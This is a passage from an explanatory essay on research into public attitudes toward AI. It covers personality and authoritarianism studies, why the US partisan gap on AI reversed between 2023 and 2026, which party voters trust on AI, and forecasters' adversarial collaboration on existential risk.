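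None of these models explained more than 3% of the variance. The survey's sample was meant to match Poland's population by age, sex, education and place of residence, so its participants were more typical of the public than Stein and colleagues' were. However, Talik removed 102 of the original 1,024 participants as statistical outliers, leaving 922. That is a large share, and some of those removed may simply have had extreme views.

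### Agreeable nurses and agreeable doctors

Two studies of healthcare students gave opposite results for agreeableness. Salem, El-Gazar and colleagues surveyed 218 nursing students at three Saudi universities in spring 2023 for *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The more agreeable students had less positive attitudes toward AI (a coefficient of −0.18) and more negative ones (0.37).

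Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The relationship between medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality*, surveyed 253 medical students in Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu in 2025. More agreeable students scored higher on both the positive subscale of the GAAIS (0.38) and the negative one (0.36). Qi and colleagues reversed the negative answers, so a higher score on the negative subscale means more tolerance of AI's faults. Salem and colleagues scored that subscale the other way round, with higher numbers meaning more negative attitudes. Agreeable students were therefore warmer towards AI in China and cooler towards it in Saudi Arabia.

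Qi and colleagues suggest that East Asian culture encourages cooperation and tolerance. A Japanese study, *GAAIS-J*, fits this explanation, but Stein and colleagues' American study had a similar result, which suggests that East Asian culture isn't necessary. Another possibility is that agreeable nurses worry about machines replacing human contact with patients, but in *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education*, more agreeable Chinese medical students worried slightly less about a decline in humane care. The Saudi and Chinese surveys also differed in year, profession and translation, any of which might matter.

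| Study | People | More agreeable people were |
|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues | 298 American adults | more favourable to AI |
| *GAAIS-J* | Japanese respondents | more favourable |
| Qi and colleagues | 253 Chinese medical students | more favourable |
| Talik | 922 Polish adults | about the same as others |
| Salem and colleagues | 218 Saudi nursing students | less favourable |

The results for neuroticism and openness are more consistent. Neurotic people were less favourable to AI in the Saudi, Chinese, Japanese and Polish studies, though not in the American one. Open people were more favourable in the Saudi, Chinese and Japanese studies, but the link was too weak to be significant in the American and Polish ones.

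Brauner and colleagues' German survey suggests that openness may affect what people expect AI to do more than how optimistic they are about it. The survey covered 71 things AI might do within ten years, from driving cars to making political decisions. More open people thought these developments more likely (a correlation of 0.14), but they didn't rate them as significantly better or less risky.

Personality seemed to matter more among the students, where it explained roughly a quarter of the variance in attitudes. That figure is probably too high. Both teams chose the traits that correlated with attitudes, then used the same students to measure how well those traits predicted attitudes. This tends to exaggerate the result because it includes traits that correlated by luck. The students were also volunteers, recruited mainly through email or messaging apps.

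### Authoritarianism and ChatGPT

An October 2026 study by Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues, *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, comes closer to politics. It measured right-wing authoritarianism (a preference for order, tradition and obedience to authority) and social dominance orientation (a preference for some groups ranking above others). It also measured personality, using a six-trait model that adds honesty-humility to traits much like the Big Five. Participants were asked about the four views of ChatGPT listed in the title.

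Jovančević and colleagues' main sample was 472 Serbian adults, 72% of them women, with an average age of 25. More authoritarian men had less positive attitudes to AI (−0.21) and were more likely to think that ChatGPT damages people's thinking (0.32). This fits the link Castelo and Ward found between conservatism and perceived risk. More authoritarian women were more likely to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity (0.13). Jovančević and colleagues write in their abstract that authoritarian women had more positive views of AI, but their estimates show almost no relationship (−0.04).

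Among women, the link between authoritarianism and seeing ChatGPT as a danger was stronger in those who knew more about AI. It was about 0.25 for women who scored one standard deviation above average on a short test of AI knowledge, and close to zero for those who scored one standard deviation below.

The differences between men and women are less certain than they look. The coefficient for authoritarianism and danger to humanity was 0.09 among men, which is not significant but is close to the women's 0.13. Social dominance was associated with positive attitudes to AI almost equally in men (0.17) and women (0.16), but only the women's figure was significant, because there were more than twice as many women. The researchers note that they didn't test whether the sexes differed.

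They then surveyed 112 Germans and another 117 Serbians. More authoritarian Germans had more negative attitudes to AI (0.25) and were more likely to think ChatGPT harms thinking, but also more likely to call it a useful learning tool. In the new Serbian sample, authoritarianism was not significantly linked to any other measure, although this group was small and the analysis combined men and women.

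There are two reasons to be cautious about all these figures. Jovančević and colleagues started with a model that fitted the data badly, then adjusted it and removed the links that weren't significant. Also, by a rough count, more than 100 links were possible for each sex, and about five of them would look significant by chance. They describe the results as exploratory.

The other problem is that some of their questionnaires were very short. The three questions on social dominance had a reliability of only 0.36, on a scale where 1 means that the answers agree perfectly and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Unreliable questions hide real relationships:

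observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

The positive attitude scale had a reliability of 0.90. A true correlation of 0.30 between social dominance and positive attitudes would appear as only about 0.17, so failing to find a correlation in a study like this is weak evidence that none exists. Talik's survey has a similar weakness because it measured each personality trait with just two questions.

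People's attitudes to AI probably also depend on which uses they have in mind. Jovančević and colleagues cite earlier research by Asbrock and colleagues, which found that more authoritarian people were much more favourable to AI for surveillance. Someone who values order might well welcome a camera that recognises criminals but distrust a chatbot that will discuss anything.

### Personality, politics and catastrophic risk

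Someone can score as an AI optimist in most of these studies without having thought about catastrophic risk. ATTARI-12 measures attitudes to AI in general, and the GAAIS includes an item on whether AI is dangerous but doesn't specify how. A person who enjoys using a chatbot but thinks it might one day help to kill everyone could still score high on the GAAIS's positive subscale. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* found that answers about existential risks and immediate risks formed separate groups, so answers about one can't be used to measure views on the other.

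Brauner and colleagues asked Germans about catastrophe. On a scale from −100 to 100, respondents rated the likelihood that AI destroys humanity within ten years at −20 on average, so they leaned towards thinking it wouldn't happen. They rated the likelihood that humans can no longer control AI at 18. But each person rated only 15 of the 71 statements, and the personality results use averages across whichever statements each person saw, so they combine views on extinction with views on AI that tells jokes. The survey also didn't measure politics.

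Of these studies, only Jovančević and colleagues' measured personality, political attitudes and a belief about danger to humanity together. It covered only danger from ChatGPT, and it measured authoritarianism, which is not the same as party or ideology. In the main sample, extraversion was the only personality trait with a significant direct link to seeing that danger, and only among women. More extraverted women were less worried (−0.17). Neither of the smaller samples showed this link. The participants were ordinary adults, many of them young, so the results can't explain why experts disagree about AI risk.

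Researchers already collect most of what a better study would need. *Hybrid Panels* includes both ATTARI-12 and a question on political leaning, and *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* combines the GAAIS with questions on economic, social and foreign policy views. The questionnaire in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) covers personality, use of AI and politics. If researchers added questions to a survey like that about how powerful AI will become and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, they could compare people who share a party but differ in personality.

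## Why the party gap reversed, and whether it will last

Personality and temperament change too slowly to explain why Republicans and Democrats swapped positions on AI between 2023 and 2026, so the cause must be something that changed in those years. A Republican who embraced AI became president. Each party's makeup may have changed, or the groups within it may have changed their minds. Jobs and data centres also took up more of the American debate about AI.

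How long the gap lasts depends on which of these explanations matters most. If people are following their leaders, a new president could close the gap or reverse it again. If Democrats are more worried because they have more to lose from AI, an election won't change that.

### Following the leaders

A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders that its supporters use to form an opinion. Few people have time to study AI policy, so it is sensible for them to adopt the view of a politician they trust, or to reject the view of one they don't. Trump called AI "scary" and "dangerous" in 2024, then made its rapid development a priority as president. Republican concern in Pew's surveys fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, which is consistent with Republicans following his cue.

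The parties' trust in the people who oversee and build AI changed even more. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026 with one from 2024. The table shows how many people had little or no confidence in the government and in companies.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
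|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Republicans went from being 16 points more distrustful of the government than Democrats to 13 points less, a swing of 29 points. Most of that probably reflects who was in office. The parties also moved 13 points apart on AI companies, even though the companies did not change hands. Democrats became warier of them while Republicans relaxed, and the companies' new closeness to Trump is an obvious possible explanation.

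Trust in regulators doesn't depend only on who governs. In 2025, Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI much more than Republicans did, although neither party runs it. Democrats may prefer its stricter approach. The parties were closer on China, which 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats distrusted, according to Anderson and Bishop.

In another survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* from early 2026, 32% of Republicans expected AI to have a positive effect on the effectiveness of government and 22% a negative one, compared with 17% and 37% of Democrats. The parties are therefore 30 points apart when negative answers are subtracted from positive ones. They are 23 points apart on films, music and other creative arts, where the president has little say, so at most a small part of the 30 points is specific to government. That part may reflect Republicans picturing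 Trump's officials using AI to cut waste, and Democrats picturing the same officials misusing it.

#### OpenAI and Anthropic

The best evidence for party cues is a comparison of two companies that make similar products. In the Axios Harris Poll 100 of May 2026, OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024. Anthropic's scores in the two parties were within a point of each other. Axios notes that Anthropic had infuriated the Trump administration earlier in the year by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

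The companies' political associations seem to matter as well as their AI. If Republicans had warmed to AI only because they liked the technology more, Anthropic should have benefited about as much as OpenAI. The gap also widened for TikTok and X, which most people know as social media. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, said the public had seen big technology companies as leaning left for a decade, and that the AI firms other than Anthropic had "all shifted to the right".

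The comparison has other possible interpretations. Anthropic is much less familiar to the public than OpenAI. Only 6% of adults in the Pew survey used its chatbot, Claude, compared with 44% who used ChatGPT, so the people who rated Anthropic may know more about AI than most and rely less on party. People may also have judged the dispute on its merits, since voters of either party can dislike mass surveillance.

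The cue theory also doesn't easily explain the size of Anthropic's gap. If Republicans followed the administration's lead, they should have rated the company much lower than Democrats did, but the two groups rated it about the same. A general Republican warmth towards AI companies may have cancelled out a specific dislike of this one, but data on one company in one year can't show that.

#### Do Republicans know what Trump thinks?

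A cue can work only on people who have noticed it, and many Republicans apparently hadn't noticed Trump's. *Trump and AI*, an unsigned online poll of 1,007 likely voters, asked whether Trump cared more about innovation or safety in AI. It ran on 15 and 16 September 2026, the same week Trump was attacking "doomers" online. Only 42% of Republicans said innovation, while 28% said safety and 30% weren't sure.

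The poll also found that 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, with 42% unsure. For their own priority, 73% chose safety and 18% chose innovation. An anonymous poll deserves some caution, but the gap between 77% and 40% is too wide to be explained by sampling error. Most Republicans had not adopted Trump's priorities on AI, though his enthusiasm may have made some of them less anxious.

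Democrats in the same poll were much surer, with 86% disapproving of Trump's handling of AI and only 10% having no opinion. So when Trump and his allies promoted AI, the main effect may have been to make Democrats suspicious of it. That would help explain why only Democratic concern clearly rose between Pew's 2025 and 2026 surveys, and why fear of extinction grew among liberals while conservatives' answers stayed about the same.

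An experiment could separate the effect of cues from the effects of everything else that happened in these years. Researchers would tell a random half of their participants that Trump wants faster AI development, tell the other half nothing, and then ask both how worried they are about AI. Any difference between the halves larger than sampling error would be the effect of the message. Surveys taken before and after an election can't isolate that effect, because jobs, prices and the technology also change between surveys.

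### Who belongs to each party

Parties also differ on AI because their members differ in age, sex, education or occupation. A gap that comes from this mix, rather than from politics, is called a composition effect. The clearest example is the gap in who uses AI at work.

*The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) uses a Gallup panel of American workers and reports that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently in their jobs in the first quarter of 2026. Education accounts for nearly all of this difference, so it is weak evidence that Democrats are keener on the technology.

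An earlier version of the paper gives the details for 2024 and 2025, from 34,749 responses by 17,369 workers. Over that period Democrats were 4.8 percentage points more likely to use AI at least a few times a week. They were also far more likely to have finished college (57% compared with 30%), and slightly less likely to have only some college education (23% compared with 30%). Compared with people who had neither, college graduates were 16.2 points more likely to use AI often, and people with some college 5.3 points more likely. The part of the party gap that education explains is therefore:

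(0.57 − 0.30) × 16.2 + (0.23 − 0.30) × 5.3 = 4.4 − 0.4 = 4.0 points

That leaves 0.8 points, which Bloom and Makridis found was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they also compared people of similar age and sex in the same broad occupation and industry, Democrats were 2.1 points *less* likely than Republicans to use AI often, so party in itself doesn't seem to lead people to use AI at work.

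#### Education, age and sex

The paper is about using AI, though, and more education may go with less worry about it. NBC News (2026) polled 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March. Micah Roberts, one of the pollsters, said that negativity towards AI fell as education rose. Democrats are more likely to have degrees, so education alone should make them the less worried party, and something else must explain their extra worry.

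Age and sex are more plausible explanations. The table gives net ratings of AI (the share with positive feelings minus the share with negative ones) from NBC News' report on the poll.

| Group | Net rating of AI |
|---|---|
| Voters aged 18–34 | −44 |
| Women aged 18–49 | −41 |
| Democrats | −36 |
| Independents | −22 |
| Republicans | 0 |
| Men over 50 | +2 |

Young people and women lean Democratic, and older men lean Republican, so part of the party gap might reflect differences in age or sex. In Gallup's panel, 46% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans are men. If women were 15 points more likely than men to be concerned about AI, that 14-point difference would add about 2 points to the party gap. This small effect would also have been present in 2023, when Republicans were more worried.

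Only changes of opinion within groups can explain a reversal, and young people's opinions did change. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* reports that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11%, even though young adults are among the heaviest users of chatbots. People aged 50 to 64 moved in the opposite direction.

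The effect on the party gap depends on how unevenly each age group is spread between the parties. For each group, it is:

(share of Democrats in the group − share of Republicans in the group) × change in the group's concern

Suppose 22% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans are under 30, and Republicans are correspondingly older. The figures in the fourth column below are assumptions like these, and the rest come from Pew.

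| Age | Concerned, 2023 | Concerned, 2026 | Democratic minus Republican share | Effect on party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 42% | 55% | +8 points | +1.0 |
| 30–49 | 48% | 51% | +4 points | +0.1 |
| 50–64 | 59% | 47% | −6 points | +0.7 |
| 65 and over | 61% | 59% | −6 points | +0.1 |

The total is about 2 points of the 20-point swing. Doubling the assumed differences between the parties would raise it only to 4. Even these figures may be too high, because politics may have caused some of the change by age. In a September 2026 poll, people aged 45 to 64 trusted Republicans over Democrats on AI by 15 points, so the fall in concern among 50- to 64-year-olds may partly reflect Republicans in that group becoming less worried.

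People also move between parties, which can lower the share of Republicans who are worried about AI without anyone changing their mind. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), a survey of about 80,000 voters, suggests that young people were less likely to vote for House Republicans in November 2026 than they had been to vote for Trump in 2024. But voting for the other side in one election isn't the same as leaving a party. And for departures alone to explain the fall in Republican concern from 59% to 49%, about a fifth of all Republicans would have had to leave, all of them worried about AI.

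#### The fear of losing a job

One party difference in Gallup's panel does not fit the composition account. Workers were asked how likely technology or AI was to eliminate their job within five years. In the data to the end of 2025, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought it at least somewhat likely, a difference that could easily be chance. By the first quarter of 2026, the gap was 4.2 points.

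Workers' education and occupations hardly change in a few months, so they can't by themselves explain why this gap opened. At the end of 2025, Democrats did work in slightly more exposed jobs, averaging 0.459 to Republicans' 0.433 on an index of how much of an occupation's work a language model could speed up. But that difference dates back to at least the spring of 2024, before Democrats were noticeably more afraid.

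Exposure could still matter when combined with bad news, because someone whose job a chatbot could partly do has more reason to take notice when companies announce cuts. Or Democrats may have become gloomier about everything under Trump, including their own jobs. Bloom and Makridis suggest that beliefs may be starting to diverge faster than people's working lives.

### A different argument about AI

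Pollsters who ask about "AI" let respondents decide what the term means. In 2021 they might have thought of a driverless car or a smart speaker. By 2026 they had heard a lot about layoffs, electricity bills and the wealth of a few companies. A Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026 found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, with the youngest adults the most pessimistic.

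Democrats worry more about these newer subjects. Annenberg found them 16 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm employment and 21 points more likely to expect it to harm the environment. Democrats are also more suspicious of AI companies. *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll by the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, found that 78% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans did not trust AI developers to give safety enough priority.

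A change of subject can therefore reverse the party gap without anyone changing their mind about anything. If w is the share of people's attention that goes to the newer subjects, the overall gap is roughly:

gap = w × (gap on newer subjects) + (1 − w) × (gap on older subjects)

Suppose Democrats are 18 points more worried about the subjects that are new since 2023, and Republicans are still 13 points more worried about the older ones, as they were about AI overall in 2023. To produce the 7-point Democratic lead in Pew's June 2026 survey, the newer subjects would have to make up (7 + 13)/(18 + 13), or about two-thirds, of what comes to mind when people think of AI. That is a large share, but not absurd for a technology that most people had barely used before 2023.

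Questions that ask about the same specific subject each time are a better test, and they suggest that a change of subject isn't the whole explanation. YouGov asked about AI ending the human race in both 2023 and 2026, and liberals' concern rose by 19 points. Pew asked about trust in AI companies in both 2024 and 2026, and a 12-point gap appeared where there had been almost none.

Conservatives had already spent much of the previous decade complaining about the power of large technology companies, which they regarded as liberal. Then the companies seemed to change sides. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026), an opinion article in Time, argues that most voters don't trust the heads of AI companies to act in society's interests. A Republican and a Democrat could agree with that and still disagree about whether those executives are a danger to people like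 them.

Party cues fit the evidence best, since the parties' views of AI companies diverged only after 2024, and one of the few companies that didn't divide them was in open conflict with the administration. The change of subject probably also contributed, especially to Democrats' fears about jobs. The two effects are hard to separate because politicians help to choose the subject. A senator who campaigns against data centres tells supporters what to think about AI while also drawing their attention to a new issue. Composition seems to have played only a small part.

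### Whether AI will go the way of climate change

Climate change is the usual example of a scientific warning that became a party dispute, and some people who work on AI safety think AI is bound to follow. They argue that a technology which affects nearly every part of society can't stay out of party politics, however carefully campaigners choose their words. Because AI's promoters have sided with the right, and the left already distrusts big business and supports regulation, they expect opposition to AI to come from the left. If safety campaigners refuse to join that opposition, they argue, another left-wing movement will form without them.

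This forecast has been fairly accurate since 2025, as Democrats have become the more worried party on most questions. But it oversimplifies the industry. Several heads of AI companies asked for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, against the president's wishes, and populists such as Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon are among the industry's harshest critics. The reversal is also a reason to doubt the forecast, because in 2023 the polls would have supported an equally confident argument that the right was more afraid of AI than the left.

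A more economic version of the forecast holds that AI will deepen an existing division because it threatens office workers, professionals and students, who lean left, while business owners save on wages and manual workers get cheap legal and medical advice. Bloom and Makridis's figures on exposed occupations give this some support, though the difference between the parties is slight. NBC's poll counts against it, since better-educated voters, whom AI supposedly threatens most, are less hostile to AI. Robots and self-driving lorries could also change who loses out.

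People's beliefs about who will gain or lose from AI seem to follow party lines. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes a survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada by the political scientist Sophie Borwein and colleagues. The survey covered what people expected AI to do to prices, product quality and jobs. The researchers then grouped respondents statistically by patterns in their answers rather than by age or income.

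The survey found four sets of beliefs, ranging from the expectation that AI would help workers and lower prices to the expectation that companies would replace workers and consumers would suffer. The most pessimistic group favoured policies to slow or prevent job losses, while the optimists preferred retraining and help for people changing careers. Borwein and colleagues found that these beliefs matched existing political preferences, and concluded that politicians could easily exploit the division. The survey was conducted only once, so it can't show whether politicians had already shaped the beliefs.

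#### The case for avoiding it

Other people in AI safety accept the comparison with climate change but draw a different lesson. They argue that climate change became partisan for three particular reasons. Carbon taxes and limits on drilling threatened specific industries, which spent decades and a lot of money presenting climate change as a left-wing cause. The remedies, such as regulation and international agreements, resembled things the left already wanted. And climate campaigners took positions on so many other issues that sceptical Republicans came to see climate action as part of a package they disliked.

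If that is right, campaigners can do something about it by sticking to AI and keeping quiet about issues like housing or the Middle East, finding allies in both parties, and giving each side its own reason to care. Conservatives might worry about children and religion, for example, and progressives about workers. This would take more self-control than most political movements manage. It also wouldn't stop a wealthy industry from trying to divide the public, as happened with climate change, and campaigners can't control that.

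So far the AI industry has been less united than the oil industry was, and less effective with voters. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), well-funded groups that favour faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories, despite working through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on American elections. One poor election doesn't show that such spending can't work, since the campaign against climate policy took decades.

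AI may also divide people who want international agreements from those who want their own country to act alone. Fox News's May poll is some evidence of this, since the parties were about 20 points apart on coordinating AI rules with other countries. Such a division would be a problem for anyone who thinks that controlling superintelligence requires a treaty.

#### What Congress has done

Republicans and Democrats in Congress have worked together on AI more than they usually do. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a provision meant to stop states from regulating AI. That September, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers of the most advanced systems submit them for government testing before release.

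The vote is better evidence than the bill, because senators introduce many bills that never pass. But the vote shows only that Republicans and Democrats could agree to let states make their own rules on AI. That appeals to conservatives for reasons unrelated to AI, and senators who agree on it may still disagree about what the rules should be.

Voters have been more willing than Congress to support federal AI rules. Most Republicans told Annenberg that the government has done too little to regulate AI, and most supported a formal review of advanced models in the poll that Cervantes describes. A Republican politician who wanted to regulate AI would not have to go against the party's own voters, as they would on a fully partisan issue.

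### Which party voters trust with AI

Most voters can say which party handles a partisan issue better, but in early 2026 most couldn't do so for AI. NBC asked which party was better on a range of subjects, four of which appear below.

| Issue | Democrats | Republicans | About the same, or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border security | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Healthcare | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| The economy | 40% | 40% | 19% |
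| AI | 19% | 20% | 57% |

The parties were level on the economy because most voters had taken a side and split evenly. They were almost level on AI, but there a majority of voters hadn't taken a side. Bill McInturff, a Republican who worked on the poll, said AI was "up for grabs".

Later polls disagree about whether either party has since grabbed it:

- In April, voters preferred Democrats on AI by 51% to 46%, a difference within the margin of error, according to Fox News' *Meta’s $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce*.
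- In mid-September, a New York Times/Siena poll put Republicans ahead by 42% to 40%, also within the margin of error, as reported by Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*.
- A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described a significant Democratic advantage.
- On 29 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) gave Democrats a lead of 42% to 29%.

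The New York Times/Siena and Quinnipiac results are hard to reconcile. In the New York Times/Siena poll, AI was the only issue on which Republicans led. In the Quinnipiac poll, Democrats led by 13 points on AI, more than on the economy (6 points) or immigration (3 points). Opinion may have moved in the two weeks between the polls, when Trump was dismissing warnings about AI and company leaders were calling for a slowdown. But the pollsters also offered different choices. In the Quinnipiac poll, 29% of voters chose neither party, compared with only 18% in the New York Times/Siena poll, and people who pick a party reluctantly may pick their usual one.

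Quinnipiac also found that voters preferred a Democratic House by 51% to 39%, a lead about as large as the Democrats' lead on AI. The lead on AI may therefore have had little to do with AI, since voters who had turned against the Republicans in general would have preferred the Democrats on almost any issue.

Democrats had a smaller advantage in polls that made it easier not to choose a party. Ortutay and Sanders report that few adults in the AP-NORC survey of late September thought either party was better on AI, although 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. In early October, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found only a small Democratic advantage, with many people unsure or trusting neither party. Disapproving of Trump's handling of AI evidently doesn't always lead people to trust Democrats on it.

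Democrats hadn't given voters much reason to trust them on AI, either. Rothschild describes them as "all over the map" on the issue, agreeing that it is urgent but lacking a common plan, and describes some Republicans as more nuanced than Trump. Voters who follow their party's lead need it to take a consistent position. Views already differ sharply by age, however. In the New York Times/Siena poll, voters under 30 preferred Democrats on AI by 32 points. If people keep the loyalties they form when young, that preference could outlast the arguments of 2026. The poll also found a gender gap, with men preferring Republicans by 14 points and women preferring Democrats by 6.

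### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that they took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, including a Senate seat in Kansas that they had last won in 1932. Democrats can now investigate the administration's dealings with AI companies, bargain over spending and block Trump's nominees.

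Chow credits anger about data centres with some of the Democrats' victories. That anger may well have helped them in places where a data centre was in dispute, but Democrats were well ahead nationally for many other reasons. The ballot measures against data centres also passed in Republican areas, so the anger could help Republican candidates who share it.

Some Republican politicians might conclude that defending AI companies loses votes and move towards Hawley's position, which would narrow the gap. Or Democratic investigations might lead Republicans to defend the companies out of loyalty to Trump, as happens with many other subjects. The second response seems somewhat more likely while Trump is president, because divided government gives each party a reason to oppose whatever the other proposes. Democrats also have a reason to move from general alarm to specific proposals now that they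 can pass bills, even if Trump can veto them.

The best test of party cues will come when the presidency next changes hands, in January 2029 at the earliest. If a Democrat wins and cues are the main cause, the shift in trust after 2024 should reverse, with Democrats trusting the government more on AI and Republicans trusting it less. Democrats should also become less worried about AI itself and Republicans more worried, though these changes should be smaller. If Democrats remain just as worried under a Democratic president, the reason is more likely to be their jobs or how AI has changed by then.

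## Whether the camps engage with each other's arguments

The party gap could close under a new president even if neither side listens to the other. Critics of left-wing writers and critics of accelerationists both complain that their opponents dismiss arguments about AI instead of answering them. Polls can't show whether these critics are right, because they measure what people believe and not how they respond to someone who disagrees.

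People who dismiss an argument without engaging with it usually misstate it, reject it without giving a reason, or talk only about the motives of whoever made it. These signs aren't conclusive, because a social media post may be too short to include reasons its author has given elsewhere. Motives can also matter when people have to take a claim on trust, such as an executive's claim about a product they are selling.

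Many objections to AI risk come with reasons. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, an online list, includes both suspicion of ulterior motives and the objection that most people who expected the world to change tremendously have been wrong.

### The ideological Turing test

Misstatement is the easiest of these faults to test for. In a June 2011 Econlib blog post, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "ideological Turing test". In an ordinary Turing test, a judge talks to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In Caplan's version, a person tries to state an opposing view so well that people who hold it take them for one of their own.

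Caplan was replying to Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, who had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, thought the reverse was true among economists, because they all learn Krugman's views in graduate school but would have to study libertarian ones in their spare time. He offered to bet on it. He would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians.

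If the voters couldn't tell who the impostor was, about one in six (17%) would pick correctly by chance. A much higher share would mean that the impostor had given themselves away, though not necessarily by misunderstanding anything. One reader, a former socialist, commented that he could still state the socialist arguments but would have trouble making them convincing. Another pointed out that a liberal posing as a conservative would fool liberals more easily than conservatives, so the judges have to hold the view being imitated.

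Caplan also insisted on comparing like with like, such as intellectuals with intellectuals, not entertainers. This matters for AI because it would be easy to compare a linguist's paper with a president's social media post and draw a conclusion about left and right.

Nobody appears to have run a full ideological Turing test on AI risk, in which judges try to tell who is arguing for a view they don't hold. Liv Boeree, who presents public conversations about technology, organised an "anti-debate" on AI regulation between Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who warns about superintelligence, and Dean Ball. After an ordinary debate, each man had to make the best case he could for the other's view and attack his own, but the audience already knew who believed what. This format can show that two people understand each other, but it can't show much about their camps because it involves only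 two people who chose to take part.

### Eight weeks of argument between forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, has done the most thorough work on whether opponents in the AI risk debate understand each other. It began with a 2022 tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting contests. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

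Some readers suspected that the participants hadn't argued for long enough, or that nobody had made the case for worry well. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find and test the reasons for their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reported the study in 2024, and a shorter paper, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), followed in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

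Researchers recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two specialists) and 11 people concerned about AI risk (AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well). For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's views. The sceptics did extra reading on AI risk and could question experts from organisations such as DeepMind.

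The participants' main task was to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and reasonably prosperous wouldn't count. The figures below are medians, except for the range.

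| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range of estimates at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Chance that AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Chance that AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
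| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

By the end, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. Most of the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20% was probably not due to persuasion. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics didn't move clearly in either direction. Their median rose slightly while their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

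#### Whether they understood each other

At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and compared people's accounts of their opponents' case with the opponents' own. The lists were similar. Both groups wrote that the sceptical case rests on how many things would have to go wrong, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how little evidence there is beyond theory. Both also named instrumental convergence as an argument for worry. This is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown.

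One sceptic, writing from the perspective of someone concerned about AI risk, accused the sceptics of "smug dismissiveness" and of having no convincing answer to instrumental convergence.

The match wasn't perfect. The sceptics also argued that 2100 is too soon for such dangerous AI and that nobody has good evidence that AI would want to harm people, but neither point was a main theme of the concerned group's summaries. The sceptics thought one of the best arguments for worry was that even unlikely disasters call for caution. The concerned group seldom used this argument, presumably because they didn't think the disaster was unlikely. Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them. The researchers judged the summaries themselves, knowing who had written what, so this was an easier test than Caplan's.

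Still, none of the three signs of dismissal fits these people well. They could state the opposing case fairly accurately, they gave reasons for rejecting it, and those reasons were mostly about AI rather than each other's motives.

#### What would change their minds

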